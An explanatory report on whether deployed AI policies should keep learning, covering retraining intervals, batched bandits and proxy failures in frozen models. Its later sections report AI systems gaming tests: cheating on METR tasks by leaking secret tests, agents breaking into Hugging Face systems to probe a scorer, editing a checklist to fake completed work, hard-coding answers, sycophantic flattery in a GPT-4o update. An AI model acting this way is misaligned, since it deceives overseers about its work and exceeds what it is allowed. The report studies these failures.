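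*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a similar learner, MemCon, that controls an agent's memory. According to Jin and colleagues, MemCon uses the success or failure of each task to learn when to retrieve, combine or forget notes.

### Steering a frozen controller towards a new goal

A controller for a machine has no prompt in which to write a new instruction. If its owners change their objective after approving it, they may be unable to retrain it because the data is no longer available or any change would require another approval. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, combine such a policy with a second one, trained separately to reflect different goals:

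new policy ∝ (frozen policy)^α × (goal policy)^(1−α)

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 1, the result is the frozen policy, and smaller values give the goal policy more influence. For continuous actions such as motor forces, the formula gives a weighted average in which a policy with a smaller standard deviation gets more weight. Suppose the frozen policy outputs a mean force of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the goal policy outputs a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With α = 0.5, the combined force is 0.28. If the goal policy's standard deviation were 1, the combined force would be 0.204, close to the frozen policy's 0.2.

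Steering is not learning, because no reward reaches the controller while it is in use. When the goal policy is poor, steering limits the damage better than following that policy alone or taking a simple average, but it often fails to improve on the frozen policy. In 12 combinations of simulated walking robots and goals, steering helped in four, made no clear difference in five and did harm in three. These counts favor steering, since Hossain and colleagues used the best-performing setting for each combination. All three harmful cases prioritized speed, at which the frozen policy was already near its limit. In a maze task that the frozen policy never solved, no amount of steering produced a success.

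### What weight updates can do that context cannot

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Monea and colleagues discarded old examples when the prompt was full. In their most stable method, they included each stored example in the prompt with a probability of 10%, so 5,000 stored examples would still put about 500 in the prompt. Weight updates can draw on millions of interactions without making the prompt longer.

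Credit assignment is also less reliable. When an agent fails after 20 steps, it has to guess which step was wrong, and it may store that guess as a rule after a single episode. A policy gradient can't isolate the wrong step from one episode any better, since it can give every step the same reward. But over many episodes, the updates for steps that appear equally often in successes and failures roughly cancel out.

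A stored lesson has no effect unless the agent retrieves it, whereas changed weights affect every response. In *Learning on the Job*, the agent had to decide to search its memory and then describe the situation well enough to find the right lesson. It could also apply a lesson to a customer whose problem only looked similar to an earlier one. Memory can preserve harmful habits as well as useful ones, although engineers can read the stored lessons and delete the bad ones.

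### Training a policy to adapt later

Developers can prepare a policy for these limits before they freeze it. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of data and usually teaches it to avoid actions that the data barely covers. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong aim if the policy will receive new evidence in use. They want training to produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that keeps a record of what has happened, keeps trying uncertain but promising actions, and switches to others when those fail.

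For example, suppose a delivery robot can use a main corridor, which always takes 10 minutes, or a side corridor, which takes 5 minutes if its door is unlocked and 20 if it is locked. The records suggest that the door is permanently unlocked in half of all buildings. A cautious policy always uses the main corridor and takes 200 minutes for 20 deliveries. An adaptive policy tries the side corridor once, remembers the result without changing its weights, and uses the faster corridor from then on. It takes 100 minutes if the door is unlocked and 210 if it is locked, an average of 155. For a single delivery, the cautious policy is better, at 10 minutes against an average of 12.5.

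Ni and colleagues add that later training may not repair an overcautious policy, because an action with almost no probability is rarely tried. They accept that policies still need to avoid serious risks, and suggest that an adaptive policy can do so while learning from what it observes. They argue for training adaptive policies but don't test the idea experimentally, though there is some evidence that this kind of training works. Song and colleagues describe earlier networks that were trained on many bandit problems and then, with fixed weights, improved on new ones whose best options were the opposite of those in training. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested had no such training, which may be one reason reward had so little effect on their behaviour.

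## Does a deployed policy need to keep learning, and how often?

A deployed policy needs to keep learning if its performance would otherwise fall and someone can still measure how well it is doing. It seldom needs to learn from each outcome immediately. In a stable environment, a policy updated a few times can perform almost as well as one updated a million times. In a changing environment, the best interval between updates depends on how quickly losses grow and how many resources each update takes.

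### The argument for never stopping

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin and colleagues consider measurable deployment, in which a limited agent still receives a reward after release. They argue that the agent should never stop using this reward to improve, because any policy it settled on would fall short of the best possible one. Either its network can't represent the best policy or training ends too soon to find it. They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

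They also list four kinds of change that a policy meets after release, and say which kind matters most in each of their cases.

| Source of change | Example | Case in which it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommender keeps suggesting one kind of content and changes what its users like | Lyft's driver matching |
| Outside dynamics | Seasons, ageing hardware, shifting markets | Robots trained in simulation |
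| Changed goals | The operator adds a safety constraint or a new objective | None |
| Novelty | Code patterns that the training data didn't contain | Cursor Tab |

An earlier review, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), classifies such changes by their scope and by what drives them.

Continual learning doesn't handle all four equally well. When the goal changes, someone has to rewrite the reward, and until then a learning agent gets better at pursuing the old goal. Changes can also come too suddenly. Behdin and colleagues mention "black swan" events, rare disasters that an agent may treat as impossible. An agent can learn from a disaster only after it has happened, which helps only if the system survives and something similar happens again. The case for continual learning is strongest when changes are gradual or recurrent, such as wear, seasons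 and shifting tastes.

### What "never stop learning" means

Behdin and colleagues use Abel and colleagues' definition, under which a reinforcement learning problem is *continual* if the best agents never stop learning. Whether an agent has stopped learning for good depends on the chosen set of behaviours.

Suppose a site can show headline A or headline B, and gets equal numbers of readers in the morning and evening. A draws 6 clicks per 100 views in the morning and 3 in the evening, while B draws 3 in the morning and 6 in the evening. An agent that isn't given the time of day can follow one of two fixed rules, always A or always B, and either averages 4.5 clicks per 100 views. An agent that keeps adjusting to recent clicks will switch headlines twice a day. It loses some clicks to exploration and to its delay in switching, but it might still average 5.5. The problem is continual because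 the best agents never settle on either rule.

If the chooser can see the time, the rule "A in the morning, B in the evening" gets 6 clicks and never needs to change. The readers are the same as before, but the problem is no longer continual because the set now contains a fixed rule that no learner can beat.

Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem can stop counting as one if a different set of basic behaviours is chosen. They anticipate the complaint that this makes the definition empty, and conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence will depend on some such reference point. They add that engineers can rarely choose the set freely in practice, because they are limited to a network of a certain size and certain training methods.

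The second reply is convincing when hardware sets the limit, but adding a clock as an input takes almost no resources. If a policy keeps going out of date, its operator should first check whether the policy lacks an input that would explain the changes.

The definition also leaves out much of what an operator has to consider. It concerns an unlimited future, while a product may be in service for two years. "Best" refers to a chosen measure of performance, which excludes the costs of updating and testing unless someone includes them. A problem can therefore be continual even if endless learning would gain too little to justify those costs.

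Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with two agents in a small grid world. At each step, the walls and rewards had a 0.001 probability of switching between ten versions, so a version lasted about 1,000 steps on average. The agents couldn't see which version they were in. Both used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, and acted at random 15% of the time. One agent had a constant step size of 0.1, meaning it moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, so an old estimate's weight fell below 10% after 22 new results. The other agent's step size shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

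### Is the world too big for any fixed policy?

The premise that deployed agents can't reach the best policy comes from the *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed presented in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta. It holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023*, 2023). *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation as a "small agent" in a "big world" that contains more information than the agent can store. Such an agent has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

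A limited agent doesn't always gain from further learning, however. If readers with morning tastes and readers with evening tastes arrive in random order, the chooser without a clock is as limited as before, but recent clicks no longer help it predict what the next reader will like. Every possible chooser then draws 4.5 clicks. Continual learning helps a limited agent only if similar situations tend to occur close together in time, so that what it has just learned stays useful for a while.

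Similar cases often arrive close together. A programmer works on one project for days, and a concert raises demand for rides all evening. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sutton, Koop and Silver in which an agent did better by tracking recent experience than by settling on a fixed solution, although the rules of its environment never changed. The agent could observe only part of what was going on, much like the chooser without a clock.

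Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by simple local rules. The environment is therefore larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They argue that any agent that stops learning in this setting does worse than it could.

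That conclusion depends heavily on the objective, called *interactivity*. In the experiments, interactivity is how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than that of a copy that has stopped, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. An operator who cares about revenue or safe landings needs separate evidence that continual learning improves those.

Their experiments also suggest a policy may be bad at continual learning even when it needs it. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind in most modern systems, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained it better as they grew, even though they can represent far fewer kinds of behaviour.

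*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the hypothesis that large models trained on varied data converge on the same representation of reality. If so, an agent with broad enough training could transfer to the real world without further learning. But it still wouldn't know about events that happened after its training, so broad training can replace weight updates only if new facts reach the policy in some other way, through its sensors, memory or prompt.

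Nobody has settled which hypothesis is closer to the truth, and some participants in the debate have a commercial interest in the answer. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Javed and Richard Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues test their argument on a simulated pendulum, a rod hinged at one end. The agent has to swing the rod up and hold it there by applying torque, a turning force. At every step it receives the reward

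r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 A²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright in radians, θ̇ is its speed of rotation and A is the torque. A rod standing still and upright earns 0, the maximum, and one hanging motionless earns about −9.9.

To imitate rust, the researchers added friction that slows the rod in proportion to its speed. The friction coefficient grew roughly with the square of time, plus a little random noise. The agent could observe the rod's position and speed but not the friction.

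The continual learner used Sarsa(λ), a standard method that estimates the value of each action and updates the estimates after every step. It chose among seven levels of torque and kept a constant step size of 0.1. Each run lasted 250,000 steps without resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the learner's policy and ran the copy without further updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

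On an ordinary pendulum, the later checkpoints did as well as the learner because the best policy stayed the same. On the rusting pendulum, the checkpoints fell behind because they were saved when friction was lower and hadn't learned the larger torques that the joint now required. The learner stayed close to the best possible performance. Behdin and colleagues present the scores only as graphs, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

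The description suggests that each checkpoint served until the next replaced it. If so, the "fixed" policy was replaced eight times, and the experiment compares continual learning with periodic retraining on a poor schedule. Friction that grows with the square of time rises five times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as between steps 30,000 and 60,000, so an interval that works early is too long later. More frequent checkpoints would have narrowed the gap between the two methods, and Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow it too.

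The experiment also didn't test the best kind of fixed policy, one with a short memory that was trained across a wide range of frictions. Such a policy might have coped with the rust without changing its weights, because an agent can infer friction from two successive readings of the rod's speed and the torque applied between them, though not from a single reading. The tokamak controller's designers prepared it for varying plasma conditions in a similar way. The pendulum learner also avoided the difficulties that Lewandowski and colleagues found in deep networks, because its estimates were simple sums of fixed features. The experiment shows that a policy can go out of date, but not that constant updates are the best remedy.

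### Retraining, generalisation and trust in the reward

The most damaging objection to the position paper is that companies already adapt their policies by retraining them. Behdin and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, and that a system that triggers its own retraining can count as a continual learner. But they object that people usually decide when to retrain, so the timing is limited by what those people know.

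This concession shifts the question from whether a policy should adapt to how often it should, and who decides. Their checklist for practitioners includes whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If none of these applies, an operator has little reason to use anything more elaborate. Waiting for human approval can also be worthwhile, since a reviewer may catch a bad update that the reward favours.

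Another objection is that good training may generalise well enough to make further learning unnecessary. Behdin and colleagues reply that broad training gives an agent a better start but can't prepare it for dynamics that a finite training phase didn't cover. They leave open how far an agent can adapt through its context alone. The delivery robot in the previous section showed that a policy with fixed weights can adapt to a change its designers anticipated, such as a locked door. The reply therefore applies mainly to changes nobody anticipated.

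The reward may be missing, late or wrong. Researchers have trained models to estimate rewards that an agent can't observe, but Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the known guarantees don't apply in their more realistic setting. They restrict their position to cases where a reward exists and can be trusted.

That restriction excludes more than they suggest. To trust a reward such as clicks, an operator needs both an accurate count and evidence that the reward still tracks its intended aim when a policy is heavily optimized to increase it.

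Behdin and colleagues also argue that a fixed policy is not the safer choice, because it will either degrade or need human intervention. This is a fair point when the environment changes. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation, but this is much weaker evidence. That literature shows that many researchers want adaptive systems to be safe, but it doesn't establish whether a particular system would be safer if it adapted.

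### Why a few updates can be enough

Clinical trials are a simple example of the problem of how often to update a policy. Doctors treat a group of patients, wait for the results and then decide how to treat the next group. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, calculated how much more *regret* this waiting causes than revising the choice after every patient. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the better treatment.

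Their method is called *explore-then-commit*. For two treatments, it works as follows.

1. Give each treatment to half of the first batch of patients.
2. When the results are in, test whether one treatment is clearly better. If so, use it for everyone from then on.
3. If not, split the next batch equally and test again.
4. If the question is still open before the last batch, use the treatment with the higher average so far. Exploring in the last batch would be pointless, since nobody would use the results.

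With T patients split into M batches of well-chosen sizes, worst-case regret grows roughly as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives these values for a million patients or a million views of a headline.

| Number of batches | Power of T | Scale of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 1,600 |
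| 5 | 0.516 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (update after every view) | 0.5 | 1,000 |

Five batches allow the policy to change only four times, yet their result is within about 25% of the result with a million batches. The number of batches needed to match constant updating grows very slowly, as log log T. Matching the best algorithms on easier problems, where one option is much better than the other, takes more batches, but the number still grows only as log T.

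When click rates are fixed, a few updates are enough because old clicks are as informative as new ones. Uncertainty about a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of views, so halving it takes 300 more views if the site has 100, and 30,000 more if it has 10,000. Updates in between barely change the estimate, so the time between updates can keep growing.

In *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) extend the result from bandits, where a choice doesn't affect later situations, to problems where it does. They had medicine in mind, where experts may have to approve every new policy before anyone uses it.

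Their algorithm keeps two sets of estimates. It updates the *running* set after every episode but chooses its actions from a *delayed* set. At first, the delayed set copies each change immediately. Later, it copies the estimate for an action in a given situation only when the number of times the agent has tried that action there has grown by a fixed fraction. Between copies, the policy stays frozen while the running set keeps updating.

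Bai and colleagues' algorithm limits how many times the policy changes, but its total regret stays within the same bound as that of an ordinary version, which might change its policy after every episode. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so going from 1,000 episodes to a million roughly doubles it. They count a change each time the preferred action changes in one situation at one step, so a company could put many such changes into a single release.

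They also prove that any algorithm whose average loss eventually vanishes needs a number of policy changes at least proportional to the number of steps, situations and actions multiplied together. The proofs cover problems small enough to list every situation in a table, so for systems built on large neural networks they offer guidance but no guarantee.

### When the rewards drift

Both results assume that the rewards stay the same. If they change, old data loses its value and the calculation comes out very differently.

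Suppose the better headline may change every 10,000 views, so a million views contain 100 periods. To make the problem easier, suppose someone tells the site when each period begins. If nothing learned in one period helps in the next, each is a new problem with a worst-case regret on the scale of √10,000 = 100. The total is 100 × 100 = 10,000, ten times the figure for a fixed environment.

If each period lasts S views, the regret over T views grows as T/√S. Doubling the number of views therefore doubles the regret, whereas in a fixed environment it raises the regret by only 41%. Better algorithms can't remove this difference, because the site has to learn something again in each new period.

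The number of updates also has to grow in proportion to time. If the site uses four batches in each period, its regret is on the order of 13,600 and it needs 400 batches in total, instead of the four or five that were almost enough before. That is still far fewer than a million, so even in a changing environment, a policy can stay fixed for thousands of views at a time, as long as it is updated several times within each period.

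In practice, nobody announces when a period begins, so the site also has to bear the cost of continued exploration.

### Calculating a retraining interval

An operator can estimate how often to retrain from two numbers. Suppose each retraining costs C dollars, including testing, and restores the policy to full performance. The daily loss then starts at zero and grows by d dollars each day. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

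C/T + dT/2

The first term is the cost of retraining spread over the interval. The second is the average loss, which is half the loss on the last day. A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second, and their sum is lowest at T = √(2C/d).

With C = $10,000 and d = $200, the best interval is √100 = 10 days. Retraining then costs an average of $1,000 a day and lost performance another $1,000, for a total of $2,000. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 would raise the total to $2,500 a day, only 25% more. Because the best interval depends on a square root, a large change in C or d has a moderate effect on it. If the loss grew four times as fast, the best interval would fall only from 10 days to 5.

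At the best interval, the loss on the last day ($2,000) equals the average daily cost. Even if the loss doesn't grow in a straight line, the best time to retrain is when the day's loss reaches the average daily cost, as long as the loss keeps rising and follows a similar course after each retraining. The loss is hard to measure and may not show on a dashboard, which is partly why operators use drift detection.

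#### How quickly does an advertising model go out of date?

*Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) explains that Twitter trained its ad models continuously because new ads, new users and changing audiences quickly made them out of date. The paper gives this as a reason for the design but does not report how much worse the models became.

In ByteDance's 2022 test on Criteo's ad clicks, the losses from delayed updates accumulated quickly in the first few hours and then largely levelled off. If losses grew steadily, the average loss would be proportional to the interval between updates, so cutting the interval from five hours to one would gain eight times as much as cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes. The measured gains in AUC were 0.12 and 0.02 percentage points, a ratio of six, which is close given the rounding. At the same rate, however, a model left without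 updates for two days would have scored about 1.3 points below the one updated every five hours, but it scored only about 0.26 points below.

When losses level off, the formula can give a retraining schedule that costs more than it saves. Suppose the daily loss in the earlier example stops growing once it reaches $1,500, after seven and a half days. Retraining every 10 days now costs about $1,940 a day, while never retraining costs $1,500 a day in the long run. Never retraining is therefore the cheapest option, even though the old policy performs worse than a fresh one every day after the first.

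Engineers could also work on improving the model instead of providing it with fresher data. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that combining decision trees with logistic regression outperformed either method alone by over 3%. That figure can't be directly ranked against ByteDance's because they use different measures, but an operator should compare the gain from faster updates with the gain from a better model.

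#### When does continual learning cost less?

With the original figures, the best retraining schedule costs $2,000 a day, so a continual learner has to keep its running costs and lost performance below that combined. If it costs $1,200 a day to run and loses another $500 to exploration and noisy updates, its total is $1,700, a saving of $300 a day.

The advantage disappears if the company automates most of the retraining work and cuts the cost of each retraining from $10,000 to $2,500. The best interval then falls to 5 days and the total cost to $1,000 a day. Better pipelines can therefore strengthen the case for periodic retraining as well as for continual learning.

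Testing also adds to the cost. If each retrained policy spends three days in testing, it is three days out of date on release, which adds 3 × $200 = $600 a day however often the policy is retrained. A continual learner that releases new versions within hours avoids most of this cost, but testers then have hours instead of days to find a fault.

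## Where do proxy failures appear when the weights are fixed?

Freezing a policy prevents one kind of proxy failure, in which the policy learns to exploit the proxy after deployment. If a frozen model writes a misleading headline that gets twice the usual clicks, those clicks can't make it write more headlines like that one. They could if the model were still learning from clicks, much as Composer learned to exploit flaws in its reward during live training. If 2% of a frozen model's headlines are misleading at release, about 2% will still be misleading a year later, as long as it gets similar stories.

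A model with fixed weights can still fail in four ways. It may have learned bad behaviour in training. Its developer may have trained and selected it using a flawed measure of success. Repeated feedback during a task may push its output towards a high score instead of a good result. If it has an external memory, it may store a shortcut that scored well and reuse it.

### Habits learned before release

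Suppose trainers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. In one training session, the agent finds a file with the expected answers and copies them into its program. The program passes, so training makes the agent more likely to look for such files. Freezing the weights at release preserves this habit, even though nobody rewards it anymore.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a great deal of cheating when it tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, after the weights were fixed. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

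METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

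| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same behavior by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Checking only whether the model's answers passed gives the highest estimate.

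These results don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheats when it works for customers. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the report because it drew on confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR's test also can't show where the habit came from. OpenAI has more direct evidence about a different model, which it used only for internal research. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during one of that model's training runs. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the model's misconduct in later security evaluations. Confirming this would require comparing the model with a similar one trained without that reinforcement.

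A deployed model may show a different habit from the one that training rewarded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained on minor reward hacks later found new ones and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. It also lists earlier reports of similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only example.

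Most such reports depend on someone reading transcripts and deciding what counts as cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting shortcuts themselves and using software to record whenever a model used one. The models played text games such as Wordle with access to a small file system, which contained shortcuts such as a hidden file with the answer or game code with an exploitable bug. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of three-game runs included at least one hack. The average was 8.5% for GPT-5.4 and 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

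If the instructions contain only the rules of Wordle, a model that reads a file in its own workspace isn't obviously cheating. A further experiment with five models gives stronger evidence because some prompts explicitly forbade hacking. The prohibition reduced the hack rate, but not to zero. Most of the models also hacked more as the games got harder, which suggests that easy tests can miss the problem.

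### Reward-seeking or habit?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that cheats is seeking reward. Some think training produces a model that works out what a scorer will accept and aims for that. Others think training strengthens certain actions, such as looking for an answer file when stuck, and the model repeats them in similar situations without aiming for reward. A frozen model can't learn from a reward, but it could still act as if someone were scoring it.

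The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose a coding agent can read the program that scores its work, and an engineer changes that program to reward long comments instead of correct answers. A reward-seeking agent should start writing long comments as soon as it reads the new program, while an agent with a habit of copying answers should keep copying them.

OpenAI's agents gave some evidence of reward-seeking in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI describes these runs as evaluations rather than training, so the weights were probably fixed.

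OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, reasoning explicitly about how training or evaluation works in order to maximise reward. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it. If they had only learned to look up answers, they would have stopped once they had one. But training could have given them a more general habit of finding out what a checker requires. Or they may have cared about the scorer only because they had been told to complete a task and thought the scorer would decide whether they had succeeded.

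Roth and colleagues' results are weak evidence in the other direction. They told some models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and others that their existence depended on winning. Neither prompt had much effect on how often the models hacked, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under greater pressure. A model that sought reward in any form should have responded more strongly. However, a promise in a prompt is very different from the numerical reward that changed the model's weights in training, and a model may have learned to ignore such promises.

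How far developers can trust their tests depends partly on whether a model misbehaves out of habit or because it is seeking reward. A habit should appear in any test that resembles real use closely enough. But a reward-seeking model might behave well when it expects a check and cheat when it doesn't. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

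### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also build a proxy failure into a frozen model by using a poor measure of success to train it and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

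OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

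Two changes to the reward weights can each pass a test and still fail together. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Two engineers each propose moving 25% of the total weight from the main reward to user ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no change) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
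| 25% (either change alone) | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 50% (both changes) | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With either change alone, training still favours the honest answer. With both, it favours flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI followed the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

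The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the thumbs-up ratings. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on the ratings makes the model more agreeable, which then looks like an improvement in the tests. The testers' judgement was more useful because it didn't depend on the ratings.

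The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

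OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job can rate an encouraging answer immediately, but may not know for months whether it was good advice. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the sycophancy.

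Freezing the weights kept users' approval of flattering answers from making the model more sycophantic during those few days. But the flaw was present from the start in a product that 500 million people used each week. Flattery can also increase across a series of frozen releases if a company trains each version on ratings of the last and releases those that users rate most highly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year.

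### Repeated feedback within one task

A frozen model can adjust its output to a proxy if it sees a score for each attempt and then tries again, as in Song and colleagues' Game of 24 experiment. When the score is flawed, repeated attempts can raise it without improving the answer, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a proxy failure with fixed weights, using college application essays. One copy of a language model acted as a judge and another as an author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. The researchers started from 23 essays written by people and hired 23 qualified readers to score every version using the same criteria as the judge.

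With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers thought the last version was worse than the one before. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The inflated scores came from the exchange between judge and author rather than from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays. When Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier versions or comments, its scores stayed close to the readers'. The gap between judge and readers also became statistically insignificant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. This would make it risky to use the same model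 to write and to check.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the readers' scores for its essays were rising towards the end. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study, led by a different Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement. The tweets became both more engaging and more toxic, although the study measured this with simulated people.

#### Finding shortcuts through reflection

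More capable models are not always safer in this respect. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave four OpenAI models a task with a checklist of research work, some of which hadn't been done. A model could get a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work appear complete. After each unsuccessful attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with the whole history in context.

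GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in this way in 10,000 separate attempts. With reflection, it did so in about 10 of 512 sequences of attempts (2%). Having more chances to find the trick can't easily explain this increase, because 10,000 independent attempts had produced no such edits. GPT-4o made the edit in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the larger models had success rates of up to 97%, and the more capable ones tended to find the trick sooner.

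Writing the reflections probably mattered. Kwon and colleagues found that models shown only earlier attempts and scores mostly copied the attempts, whereas writing a reflection can help a model use a low score to make a new plan. But the task also made cheating unusually likely, since no honest answer could earn a high reward. Some models didn't intend to deceive anyone and tried to finish the missing work, even though the instructions said it was too late. Models rewrote the program that calculated their reward only when the researchers had first trained them further.

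These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, whose stronger model had the smaller problem, but the tasks required different abilities. A stronger model may both judge essays more accurately and find a trick that a weaker model would miss.

#### Correct programs and wrong tests

Feedback can also mislead a model that has already solved its task. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added incorrect tests to programming problems and reported the failures to the model. In one example, the model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests, which were correct, but failed two incorrect public tests. After seeing one of these failures, the model changed the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Other models hard-coded the wrong answer for a particular input.

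This happened with both open and proprietary models, including recent ones. It is a milder fault than falsifying a checklist, since a human programmer might also trust a test that the employer provided. But it is probably more common in ordinary work, because developers increasingly use software to write their tests and some of those tests are wrong. Training on examples with incorrect tests reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

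Filtering the feedback can make proxy failures worse. Monea and colleagues got their best results by keeping only correct guesses in the prompt, which works well when the check is accurate. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that if a flawed reward model does the filtering, attempts that exploit its flaws are the most likely to remain. These attempts then serve as examples of good work in the prompt, and the model produces more like them.

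### Shortcuts stored in memory

In-context reward hacking usually ends with the session, but a stored shortcut can affect later tasks. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering all the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover and use a hidden answer file, but once they had, they almost always used it again. A simpler explanation for this behaviour, which Roth and colleagues call "addictive", is that the models now knew where the answers were.

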